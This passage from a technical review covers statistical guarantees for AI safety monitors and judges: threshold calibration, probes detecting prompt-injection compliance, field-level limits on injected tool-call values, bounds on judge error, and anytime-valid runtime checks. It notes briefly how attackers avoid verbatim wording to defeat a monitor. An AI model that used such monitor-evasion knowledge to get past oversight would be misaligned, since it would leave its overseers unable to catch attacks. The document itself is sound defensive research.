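*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the requirement. For each setting, it uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that the true error rate is above the limit ε, and certifies the setting only if the test rejects that hypothesis. The test uses a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of a result at least this good if the hypothesis were true. If n calibration cases contain no errors, the p-value is (1 − ε)ⁿ.

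The Bonferroni correction is one way to account for testing many settings. It divides δ by the number of settings, as in the earlier comparison of 20 monitors. For 100 settings, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, it raises the required number of clean cases from 299 to 757.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids the increase. Before looking at the calibration data, the engineers order the settings, most promising first. They then test each one in turn at the full δ and stop at the first that fails. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most δ. So 299 clean cases are again enough, but if the engineers choose a poor order and the first setting fails, they can't certify any setting.

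The engineers can then choose any of the certified settings, even using the same data to find the one that detects the most attacks. A setting can combine several numbers, such as a threshold and how many low scores in a row trigger the alarm. The method can also enforce several limits at once, such as at most 5% false alarms and at most 5% misses. Under these limits, it would very probably certify no setting for Llama Guard on the red-team conversations, where misses stayed above 20%.

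### When no threshold can meet the limit

Sometimes the data are plentiful but the model is wrong too often. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026), a single-author preprint, considers systems that release an output only when its confidence score is high enough. The limit ε applies to the error rate among released outputs.

Let μ be the model's error rate before anything is withheld, and p the share of outputs released. Errors among the released outputs make up at most εp of all outputs. The withheld outputs can at worst all be wrong, which adds at most 1 − p. So μ ≤ εp + (1 − p), and rearranging gives

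share withheld ≥ (μ − ε)/(1 − ε).

In the mathematics experiment, Mistral-7B got 74% of its answers wrong. Even a perfect verifier would have to withhold 71% of all its answers to keep the error rate among the released ones to 10%. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 10% wrong, so a perfect verifier could release all its answers under the 10% limit and would have to withhold about 5% of them under a 5% limit.

This minimum depends only on the model's error rate, and actual confidence scores exceed it because they also withhold correct answers. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, using six open-weight models and limits between 5% and 20%. The tasks included extracting names from text, answering factual questions and filling in structured data records. A method based on Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, one that also used the observed variance certified 72, and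 one based on e-values certified 80, or 11% of the total.

Those certificates were reliable, with only one certified combination per method exceeding its limit on the test cases over five random splits of the data. Most of the certificates came from the structured records, where the models' average error was about 3%. On one set of factual questions the average error was 80%, and no method certified anything.

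Better statistical methods helped mainly when errors were rare. Among the combinations where the loss varied most, no method certified more than 1.3%. For these tasks, the company needs a more accurate model or a looser limit. With a limit of 40%, the best method certified 28% of the combinations for extracting names, which might be useful if people check the results.

Kotte also calibrated thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. On the new datasets the models erred 40% to 84% of the time, so any valid method would have had to withhold between a third and four-fifths of the outputs. A company can check for this problem with little effort by labelling some outputs from the new setting and estimating μ before calibrating.

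### What counts as one alarm

Suppose a company calibrates its monitor so that 1% of safe replies trigger a false alarm. If each safe conversation contains 20 replies and the alarms are independent, about 18% of safe conversations will have at least one false alarm. The figure is 1% if false alarms always affect all 20 replies in a conversation or none, and 20% if no conversation ever has more than one. Because the rate per reply doesn't determine the rate per conversation, the company has to calibrate for whichever rate it intends to promise.

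Schirmer and colleagues count any alarms within an output as one false alarm. Their guarantee therefore accounts for the many steps within an output, but an agent may produce many outputs during a single task. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) studies this problem for activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per opportunity, ten independent opportunities give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

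Gao's main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and banking while attackers hide instructions in the text the tools return. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read a hidden instruction but before it acted, the probe predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. Gao ran each case ten times, as a system that retries tasks might. A case had a false alarm if the probe flagged any of its safe attempts, and a detection if the probe flagged any unsafe one.

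To set the thresholds, Gao took 100 calibration cases and found the highest danger score among the safe attempts in each. Setting the threshold at the fifth highest of these scores limits the false-alarm rate to 8.9% with 95% confidence, which is within a tolerance of 10%. For a tolerance of 5%, Gao used the second highest score. Gao then ran the test once, on different user tasks, without retraining or adjusting anything.

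The threshold was meant to allow at most 10% false alarms, but the main probe gave false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a false-alarm rate at least this high would have been about 0.2%. The new user tasks evidently differed from the old ones in a way that affected the probe. Locking the threshold could not correct for this difference, because the threshold was valid only for cases like those used for calibration.

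At the stricter threshold, the probe raised no false alarms and detected 2 of 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Another version, which averaged the activations over the whole request, detected none of the 38, even though its area under the ROC curve, the usual measure of a probe's quality, was 0.92. A randomly chosen unsafe attempt therefore had a 92% chance of a higher danger score than a randomly chosen safe one. The measure averages over all such pairs, but an alarm with few false positives depends on whether unsafe attempts score above the highest-scoring safe ones. Gao treats the detection results as inconclusive because the plan required at least 40 cases with unsafe attempts.

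A second benchmark, of web browser tasks, had only 23 independent calibration cases. A 10% limit at 95% confidence requires 29 and a 5% limit requires 59, so Gao's procedure set no threshold. The test runs contained 2,237 scored actions, but actions from the same task template are not independent. The monitor raised no alarms because it had no threshold, and Gao rightly does not report this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

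Probes did help on two other datasets. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm limit, combining activations with information from the text raised the detection rate from 38% to 64% for high-stakes inputs and from 61% to 72% for inputs a model would refuse. Activation probes can therefore improve a monitor, but none of Gao's four case studies supported a claim that the complete alarm system was valid.

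Setting an alarm threshold is also difficult when a monitor's decisions affect its later scores. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents such a monitor for agents that schedule engine maintenance. Since an engine's remaining life cannot increase, the monitor compares each new prediction of remaining life with the last few it accepted. When it rejects a prediction, its basis for comparison becomes out of date, which can lead it to reject the next one too. On one dataset, thresholds calibrated on separate windows of sensor data for a 5% false-alarm rate flagged 14% of the clean windows.

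Arunkumar and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole engine histories. The loss for each history was the share of its windows that the running monitor flagged. This loss can rise or fall as the threshold loosens, so they used the repair that replaces it with the worst loss at any looser threshold. The monitor then flagged 2.7% of all clean windows in the test data. A 5% limit requires at least 19 engine histories, however many windows each contains. The limit applies to the average over engines, so a particular engine could still have many more false alarms.

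### Separate limits for the parts of a tool call

The fields in an agent's tool call carry different risks. In a payment, text from an email might properly supply the message to the recipient, but it should not change the account number. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calls a field violated when untrusted text has changed its value against the user's intention. The paper shows how a limit on the average violation rate across all fields can leave the dangerous ones unprotected.

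About 12% of the fields in their data were targets, such as recipients and accounts. If at most 1% of all fields are violated and get past the monitor, those violations could all be in targets, where the rate would be about 8% (1% divided by 0.12). In one experiment on InjecAgent, another benchmark of hidden instructions, a monitor with an overall limit of 10% had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

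To address this, Rahman and colleagues calibrate each role a field can play separately, as Vovk did for spam and legitimate email. Targets, credentials, commands and ordinary content each get their own limit and threshold from conformal risk control. As before, a limit of 1% requires 99 calibration fields in a role. Each of the six language models they tested had between 145 and 531 target fields for calibration, which was enough. Credentials were much rarer, with at most 22, so they were pooled with targets and commands. The guarantee covers the pool as a whole, so credentials alone could exceed the limit.

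The test replayed recorded agent runs. The monitor's score compared each value with the untrusted text and with the user's own request, and the monitor flagged values that resembled the untrusted text more. Without a defence, at least one violated high-risk field got through in 39.7% of attacked runs, compared with none when the monitor used separate limits. However, the monitor also blocked or changed 31% of harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35% to 10% if the system rejected flagged calls, or to 25% if it replaced flagged values with trusted ones. A simpler monitor, modelled on an existing defence called PACT, let 2.1% of attacks through, with 27% or 32% of tasks completed. Which monitor is better depends on how much damage a successful attack would do.

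The guarantee also depends on how common attacks are, because the violation rate counts harmless fields in its denominator. Between 85% and 94% of the target fields in these benchmarks had been attacked. If attackers reached only one target field in 1,000 in real use, a 1% limit would hold even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues give a version that calibrates only on attacked fields. It limits the share of attacks that get through, provided future attacks resemble those used for calibration. Fields from the same run may be related, so the high-confidence form of the guarantee is safest when each run contributes one field per role.

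Attackers can also avoid putting the harmful value word for word in the text. When Rahman and colleagues removed the exact wording from the monitor's view, one score's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.76 to 0.39, worse than guessing. After recalibration on such attacks, violations in target fields stayed at or below 0.06%, but the monitor blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

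## Learned safety judges and the evaluations that use them

The verifiers in the previous section are judges, which are language models that read a request and a reply and label the reply safe or unsafe. A developer who uses a judge as a monitor needs to know how often it will be wrong on new replies. She can also use it instead of human graders to score an evaluation of another model, but then its mistakes distort the failure rate she measures.

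### A bound from the training data

A company usually adapts an existing judge to its own rules by training it on labelled examples. If the company has only a few hundred, it may not want to set any aside for testing. The judge's error on its training data is normally lower than its error on new examples, and a PAC-Bayes bound limits the difference.

Before seeing the data, the company chooses a prior P, which gives a weight to every judge that training could produce. The weights add up to at most 1. Training then yields Q, a distribution over judges. In David McAllester's classic version, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every Q at once:

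true error of Q ≤ observed error of Q + √( [KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ)] / (2n) ).

The observed error is the error on the n training cases. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far Q has moved from P, and is zero if they are the same. The logarithm accounts for the confidence level, and is 6.7 for 792 cases and 95% confidence. The prior doesn't have to be a correct belief, because a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false.

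A company normally deploys one particular judge rather than drawing one at random from several. Q then puts all its weight on that judge, and the divergence is ln(1/w), where w is the judge's weight under P. A common prior assigns a weight of about 2^−L to a judge that takes L bits to describe, so the divergence is about L × ln 2, or 0.69 per bit. The uniform convergence bound for a million candidate monitors worked similarly, except that it gave every candidate an equal share of δ, which corresponds to a description of about 20 bits. With this prior, a judge with a shorter description gets a larger share and a tighter bound.

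### Describing only the change

A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits to describe in full, which is why the formula in the first section required 220 billion cases. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) describes only what training changed. The original judge existed before the company's sample, so its weights add nothing to L.

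The length of the description depends on how the company trains. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a standard method, freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to each large weight matrix. On the largest dataset, these matrices took between 800,000 and 28 million bits to describe, even after compression. TinyLoRA trains far fewer numbers, which control fixed random changes to the weights. Lamb and colleagues used a form with as little as one number per layer, so they could adapt an 8-billion-parameter judge with 32 layers by changing 32 numbers. They rounded each number to −s, 0 or s, so each takes 2 bits.

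The scale s takes 16 bits. With a separate scale for each layer, the scales take 512 bits and the numbers themselves only 64. The paper's new variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole judge, which cuts the total from 576 bits to 80. With 792 cases and 95% confidence, McAllester's formula gives a margin of about 51 percentage points for the 576-bit description and 21 for the 80-bit one.

### Bounds for five judges

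Lamb and colleagues adapted two Llama Guard 3 judges and three Qwen3Guard judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to four public datasets. Egida contains replies by ten open-weight models to jailbreak attempts, OpenAI Moderation contains user prompts without replies, and Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails contain requests with replies. The bounds come from a tighter formula than McAllester's, which lowers them by about 1.5 points on average. The table gives the range over the five judges, at 95% confidence.

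| Dataset | Training cases | Test error, standard LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The table omits bounds for standard LoRA because all of them were vacuous. Each bound adds a margin to the observed error rate, and that margin depends on the ratio of description length to training cases. On BeaverTails, even the shortest LoRA description, at 800,000 bits, gives a margin of 96 percentage points by McAllester's formula. Reducing that margin to 10 points would take about 28 million labelled cases.

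The size of the original judge hardly affects the bound, which on Egida was 36.7% for the smallest Qwen judge and 36.0% for the largest. With about 1,000 cases, rounding to 2 bits per number gave the tightest bounds on average. On the two larger datasets, 4 bits did better because description length mattered less and coarse rounding added errors.

The judges with the tighter bound are less accurate. On Egida, standard LoRA judges had error rates of only about 10%, and the LoRA-GT judges' rates were 3 to 9 percentage points higher. The comparison is rough because the test set has 196 cases and the LoRA figures are for the settings with the lowest test error. Still, Lamb and colleagues call the loss of accuracy generally slight, which seems to understate it for the smaller datasets.

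A bound below 100% can still exclude very little. Lamb and colleagues also bound the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's probability and the correct label (0 or 1). A judge that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25. On Egida, the five bounds were between 0.31 and 0.34, so they don't show that any of the judges does better than always answering 50%. On OpenAI Moderation's 1,344 cases, four of the five bounds were below 0.25.

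The main bounds also apply only to the overall error rate, which combines misses and false alarms. If half of the replies are unsafe, an overall error rate of 36% could mean a miss rate of 72%, if every error is a miss. A company that cares about misses would have to apply the bound to its unsafe cases alone, which leaves fewer cases and a wider margin.

### When a held-out test does better

If the company had 792 fresh cases, the one-sided Hoeffding inequality would give a margin of 4.3 points at 95% confidence. The training-data bounds for Egida were 19 to 24 points above the judges' test error. The margin from fresh cases is also the same for every judge, including one trained with standard LoRA.

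Far fewer than 792 fresh cases can give a much stronger guarantee than the best training-data bound of 36%. On the 196 Egida test cases, the best of six LoRA settings for the smallest Qwen judge had an error rate of 8.7%. After a correction for choosing among six settings, Hoeffding's inequality puts the true error rate at no more than about 20%. This judge is also more accurate than the one with the 36% bound.

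Lamb and colleagues made a similar comparison by holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. On Egida and OpenAI Moderation, the held-out bound became tighter at about 10%, or roughly 80 and 130 cases respectively. On Aegis, this happened at about 1%. On BeaverTails, the two kinds of bound stayed within 3 points of each other.

A training-data bound is still useful if the company can't spare even 80 cases for a held-out test, or if it wants to deploy a judge trained on every label it has. A held-out test covers only the judge trained on the 90% of labels that weren't held out. The bound also holds for every judge at once, so a company can use it even after losing count of how many versions it tried on its held-out data. The judge's description only has to record which settings the company chose, and choosing among 1,000 combinations adds 10 bits.

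Both kinds of guarantee require i.i.d. cases from the deployment distribution. For a judge, that distribution depends on the model whose replies it reads and on that model's system prompt and sampling settings. The Egida bounds apply to the mixture of ten models, not to any one of them. Lamb and colleagues note that if the model changes, the company can recompute the bound for the same judge from a new labelled sample. But the new cases are held-out data, because the judge was fixed before they were collected. Hoeffding's inequality would therefore give a tighter bound, one that doesn't depend on the judge's description length.

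The training-data bound also requires that the original judge did not learn from the same sample. The four datasets are public, and Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of any overlap. A company that labels its own new cases can be more confident that there is none.

### How a judge's errors distort a failure rate

Suppose the company now uses its judge to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful replies. Let R be the chatbot's true failure rate, m the judge's miss rate and f its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share 1 − m of the harmful replies and a share f of the others, so

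share flagged = R(1 − m) + (1 − R)f.

If 1% of replies are harmful, and the judge misses 20% of those and flags 2% of the rest, it will flag about 2.8% of all replies (0.8% harmful and 1.98% harmless). The measured failure rate is then nearly three times the true one, and more than two-thirds of the flagged replies are harmless. The measured rate can also be too low. If 10% of replies are harmful and the judge misses half of them but raises no false alarms, the measured rate is 5%. Collecting more replies does not correct either error.

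A company that knows m and f can solve the equation for the true rate:

R = (share flagged − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the first example, this gives (2.78% − 2%)/0.78 = 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate f when failures are rare. If f is really 1% and the company believes it is 2%, the judge will flag 1.79% of replies, and the formula will give a failure rate of about −0.3%. To estimate a false-alarm rate of 2% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 19,600 harmless replies.

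A result with no flagged replies is easier to interpret, because false alarms can only raise the flagged share. If the judge flags none of 520 replies, the exact upper bound on the flagged share is 0.57%. If the company also knows that the judge misses at most 20% of harmful replies, the true failure rate is at most 0.57%/0.8, or 0.72%.

### A test that allows for uncertainty about the judge

In practice the company must estimate m and f from a human-labelled sample. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. The company wants to certify that the failure rate is below a limit ε, using a small set of replies with human labels and a large set that only the judge has labelled.

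The test first converts the limit to the judge's scale. A chatbot with a true failure rate of exactly ε would have a flagged share of

ε′ = ε(1 − m) + (1 − ε)f.

The company certifies the chatbot if the flagged share in the large set is below

ε′ − 1.645 × √( ε′(1 − ε′)/N + ε² m(1 − m)/n₁ + (1 − ε)² f(1 − f)/n₀ ),

where N is the number of judge-labelled replies, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless replies in the human-labelled set. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. The first term under the root is the sampling error in the large set, and the other two come from not knowing m and f exactly.

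Suppose the limit is 25% and people have labelled 100 replies, 20 of them harmful. The judge misses 2 of the 20 and flags 4 of the other 80, so the estimates are 10% for m and 5% for f. It then flags 22% of 10,000 further replies. At these estimated rates, the judge would flag 26.25% of replies if 25% were harmful. Subtracting the correction gives a threshold of 22.1%, so the chatbot passes. With the 100 human labels alone, the corresponding test would require an observed failure rate below 17.9%, and the chatbot would fail at 20%.

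Uncertainty about the judge accounts for about 97% of the variance in this example, so having the judge label a million replies instead of 10,000 would barely change the threshold. A test that knows m and f exactly would have more power, and Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap". The main way to reduce it is to collect more human labels.

### When human labels alone do better

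Feng and colleagues also work out when the judge is worth using. With large samples, their test is more likely to certify an acceptable model than a test on the human labels alone if and only if

(1 − m − f)² > [ ε² m(1 − m)/R + (1 − ε)² f(1 − f)/(1 − R) ] / [R(1 − R)].

The left side measures how well the judge separates harmful from harmless replies. The right side compares the uncertainty about its error rates with the sampling variation in human labels. If the limit is 25%, the true rate is 20% and the miss rate is 10%, the judge helps with a false-alarm rate of 10% but not with one of 15%.

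The requirement is much stricter for rare failures. If the limit on the failure rate is 1%, the true rate is 0.5% and the judge misses 10% of failures, the judge helps only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.2%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies would be worse than no judge, however many replies it labelled.

Feng and colleagues ran the test on simulated data and on three real datasets. Two involved small models that classify comments as toxic or hateful, and the third involved a chatbot's replies. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the test wrongly certified a model about 5% of the time or less. It did much better than a test using human labels alone when the judge was good, but worse when the judge was poor.

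In one of their examples, the test passed a classifier of hateful comments that was wrong 41% of the time, although the limit was 30%. In a human-labelled set of 25 comments, the judge found all 8 of the classifier's errors but also flagged 9 of its 17 correct answers, so the estimated false-alarm rate f was 53%. That raised the limit on the judge's scale to 67% and the corrected threshold to about 46%. The judge flagged 44.7% of the large set, which was below the threshold, so the classifier passed. The company could have noticed the problem, because a flagged share below the estimated false-alarm rate implies a negative failure rate, here about −17%.

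The theorem is weaker than the finite-sample control of false certification claimed in the abstract. It bounds the probability of false certification by 5% plus a term of unspecified size that shrinks with the square root of each sample size. With 20 labelled failures, a reader cannot tell from the theorem whether the probability is 6% or 30%. If the judge has no misses in the human-labelled set, the test also treats m as known with certainty, the same defect that normal intervals have for a benchmark with no failures. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures or very small labelled sets, and suggest exact binomial bounds as future work.

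To get a true finite-sample guarantee, the company can calculate exact upper bounds on the flagged share and on m, and an exact lower bound on f, using a third of δ for each. Putting these bounds into the formula for R gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For the chatbot that passed at 25%, that limit is about 33%. The exact bound from the 100 human labels alone is about 28%, so the judge no longer helps under this stricter standard.

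### Prediction-powered inference

Feng and colleagues' test uses the human labels only to learn the judge's error rates and ignores what they show directly about the chatbot. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. As Feng and colleagues set it out, the estimate is

human rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the human-labelled set).

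For example, people find that 1.2% of 1,000 replies are harmful. The judge flags 3.1% of the same replies and 2.8% of 100,000 others, so the human-labelled sample probably contained slightly more suspicious replies than usual. Subtracting the 0.3-point difference, with a weight λ of 1, lowers the estimate from 1.2% to 0.9%.

The judge can be arbitrarily bad without biasing this estimate, provided λ is fixed in advance. If both sets come from the same distribution, the judge's expected flag rate is the same in each, so the correction is zero on average. How much the judge reduces variance depends on how closely its labels follow the human ones. The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, estimates the λ that minimizes variance.

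The weight matters a great deal when failures are rare. With a true failure rate of 1%, a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, a weight of 1 more than doubles the variance compared with using the human labels alone. The best weight is about 0.29, and even with unlimited judge labels, it makes 1,000 human labels only as precise as about 1,290 used alone. With a failure rate of 20%, a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, unlimited judge labels and the best weight for those rates make 1,000 human labels as precise as about 3,100. By the same large-sample reasoning, Feng and colleagues' test would make 1,000 human labels worth about 1,900 at those rates if the limit were 25%.

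This agrees with the experiments, in which prediction-powered tests usually detected acceptable models more often than Feng and colleagues' own test. Feng and colleagues defend their method as a diagnostic tool because it shows whether the judge's misses or its false alarms are the problem. Neither approach did as well as a test that used the judge's exact error rates.

The standard prediction-powered tests also rely on a normal approximation, so their guarantees too hold only as the sample size goes to infinity. When λ is 1, a company could apply Hoeffding's inequality to the differences between human and judge labels. But those differences range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles the margin from the human-labelled set and cancels the benefit of using the judge. The empirical Bernstein inequality can preserve some of that benefit when the judge rarely disagrees with people.

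### Agreement on selected cases

A company can also rely on the judge only when the judge is confident, and send the other cases to people. In a method by Jung and colleagues (2024), the judge chooses the better of two replies, and the company accepts the choice only if the judge's confidence exceeds a threshold. Calibrating the threshold on human choices limits how often the judge disagrees with people in the accepted cases.

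Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, extend this to choosing the best of 5, 10 or 20 replies. With more candidates, confidence predicts agreement less well, because the judge must divide its probability among all of them. They compared agreement rates at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a higher threshold had a lower agreement rate. For a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge choosing among summaries, the share of such reversals rose from 14% with 5 candidates to 34% with 20. The share would be about 50% if confidence carried no information.

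Their method has two stages. In the first, the judge ranks the candidates, and conformal calibration sets how many of the top ones to shortlist so that the human favourite is included at least, say, 90% of the time. In the second, the judge picks one reply from the shortlist, and the company accepts it only if its score is far enough ahead of the next best. The company sets the required lead by fixed-sequence testing, starting from the strictest value and comparing an exact binomial bound on disagreement with the company's limit. Within each stage, reversals were at most 8% across four datasets and the three reported judges. If disagreement in the second stage is also limited to 10%, the combined guarantee is that people agree with at least 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the accepted choices.

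The combined guarantee needs an assumption beyond exchangeable data, because the 90% for the shortlist is an average over all cases and the company acts only on the accepted ones. If the company accepts 20% of cases, and these include every case where the shortlist omits the human favourite, half of the accepted choices will be wrong. Li and colleagues therefore assume that omissions do not become more common as the lead grows. Their data support this but cannot guarantee it for future cases.

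The company could avoid the assumption by applying the binomial bound to all disagreements among accepted cases, including those where the shortlist was wrong. Fixed-sequence testing would still be valid, but it might stop early, in which case the company would accept few or no cases.

Accepted cases are not a fair sample for measuring a failure rate, because the judge tends to have lower confidence on harder cases. Suppose the company applies the same idea to safe-or-unsafe labels. The judge labels the 80% of replies on which it has high confidence, with at most 5% disagreement, and people label the rest. At most 4% of all the labels are then wrong, so the measured failure rate is within 4 points of what people would have found. That may be precise enough for a limit of 25%, but not for a limit of 1%. Reducing the possible error to 0.1 points would take about 2,400 accepted calibration cases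 with no disagreements. People could check a failure limit of 0.1% directly by labelling 2,995 replies and finding no failures, so the judge saves little work unless the company can reuse its calibration for later evaluations of similar replies.

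## Checking a guarantee after deployment

A bound from pre-release testing applies to later cases only if they resemble the test cases. Once a monitor is in use, its developer can check the bound against new cases as they arrive. The check has to remain valid no matter how often the developer repeats it. It also requires examples of cases the monitor missed, which nobody reports.

### A safety certificate for a robot

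Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, study the problem for robots and other control systems. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives a number for every state of the system, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints. It must meet three conditions:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

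If all three conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most B's starting value. This is because the average of B, measured when each run becomes unsafe or ends, is no higher than it was at the start, and B is at least 1 whenever a run becomes unsafe. A robot that starts where B is 0.04 therefore has at most a 4% chance of becoming unsafe.

Engineers often train B as a neural network on recorded or simulated runs. They can build the first two conditions into the network, but the third depends on how the robot actually moves, so it may be false from the start or become false when a joint wears out.

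An engineer can watch for this by recording B during each run. B will sometimes rise even if the certificate is valid, because the third condition limits only its expected value. She therefore needs a statistical test that gives a result after every step, so that she can stop the robot in time.

### Repeated looks at the same test

An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the tester looks at the data once, at a sample size fixed in advance. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* reports the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers compare two equally good treatments and repeat a 5% test as patients accumulate. The chance is 14% after five looks, 19% after ten, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. With unlimited looks it reaches 100%, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) also notes.

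Ten looks at accumulating data inflate the rate less than the ten independent opportunities in Gao's example, because the looks share most of their cases.

The same thing happens with the request monitor. Suppose its true miss rate is exactly 1%, and the company raises an alarm whenever the probability of seeing at least as many misses as it has so far would be below 5% at that rate. One miss in the first five dangerous requests triggers an alarm, as do two in the first 35. If the company checks after every request, the chance of a false alarm reaches 8.3% by the 35th dangerous request.

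Medical researchers often plan a fixed number of looks at the data and use a stricter test at each one. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten looks at a significance level of 1.07% each keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%. That suits a trial with a planned end, but a deployed monitor may be checked indefinitely.

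### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Anytime-valid tests keep their false-alarm limit however often the tester checks the data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains them as bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets against a hypothesis, never going into debt, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable to her if the hypothesis were true. If it is true, her expected wealth is at most 1 whenever she decides to stop. An e-process is a running measure of evidence with the same properties as her wealth.

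Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if the hypothesis is true,

P(the e-process ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

With α at 5%, the threshold is 20. Suppose the sceptic plans to stop as soon as she has 20 units. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 units, her expected wealth would exceed 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible under the hypothesis.

*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which a true null hypothesis was tested after every ten survey respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Repeating an ordinary test greatly inflated the false-positive rate, but an anytime-valid test kept it below 5%.

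Cao and colleagues bet against the third condition of the barrier certificate. Their evidence starts at 1, and after each step they multiply it by

1 + λ × (new value of B − old value of B).

The stake λ lies between zero and 1 divided by the old value of B, inclusive, so the factor cannot go negative. If the certificate is valid, B's expected change is zero or less, so the factor's expected value is at most 1. The stake may depend on anything that happened before the step. Cao and colleagues raise it when B has recently been rising steadily and set it to zero when B has fallen on balance.

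The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single run, because the evidence resets to 1 at the start of each run. To limit the chance of any false alarm in 100 runs to 5%, an engineer could allow 0.05% per run, which raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000. An alarm is evidence that the certificate is wrong, not that the robot is about to become unsafe. In one of the experiments, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none became unsafe. The limit also doesn't ensure that an invalid certificate will trigger an alarm.

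### Tests on simulated systems and a robot arm

Cao and colleagues first tested two systems with certificates they had proved valid. They used 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs of up to 400 steps from each. At a 5% limit, the false-alarm rate from the worst starting state was 0.9% on one system and zero on the other.

The next test used two invalid certificates. One became invalid when a disturbance was added at step 100, and the other, a neural network, was invalid from the start. The alarm rate exceeded 5% for 82% of starting states in the first case and 79% in the second. With a simpler method, which raises an alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value, those figures were 18% and 24%.

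Detection was slow for the neural-network certificate. The evidence took about 300 steps to reach the threshold, and monitoring for only 100 steps produced no alarms. Without intervention, 43% of runs became unsafe. Stopping runs at the alarm reduced that to 23%, with a threshold that required more evidence early in the run.

The last experiment used a simulated robot arm controlled by π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks, such as opening a drawer, and counted as unsafe if it left a box-shaped workspace. Cao and colleagues introduced six faults, including rotated commands and a constant push on the hand, for a total of 180 faulty runs. An alarm locked the arm's brakes. The table compares three ways of setting the threshold.

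| Alarm threshold | Limit on false alarms per run | Faulty runs with an alarm | Faulty runs that became unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic stop | – | – | 83 |
| Lower early in the run | 27% | 137 | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 131 | 40 |
| Higher early in the run | 10% | 63 | 65 |

The paper's main result, a fall from 83 unsafe runs to 19, comes from the threshold with the weakest limit on false alarms. That threshold rises from about 3.7 to 10 during the run, so an arm with a valid certificate could trigger a false alarm up to 27% of the time. None of the 30 runs without a fault raised an alarm, but the exact binomial bound still allows a false-alarm rate of up to 9.5%.

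With the lower early threshold, when an alarm came before the arm left the workspace, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. Under some faults the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. Stopping the arm also did not help it complete its tasks, since it finished 10 of the 180 faulty runs with the stop and 12 without it. Cao and colleagues then used data from additional faulty runs to correct the arm's commands, after which it finished 101 runs and left the workspace in one.

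### Betting on a miss rate of 5%

The company can use the same kind of test to find out whether its request monitor's miss rate has risen above 1%. Suppose for now that it can draw dangerous requests at random from real use and check whether the monitor caught each one. The company has to choose a higher rate to bet on, say 5%.

Ramdas and colleagues explain that the best bet is the likelihood ratio between the two rates. A miss multiplies the evidence by 0.05/0.01, or 5. A catch multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true miss rate is 1%, the expected factor is

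0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 ≈ 1,

and it is lower if the true rate is lower. The evidence is therefore an e-process for the hypothesis that the miss rate is at most 1%, and an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

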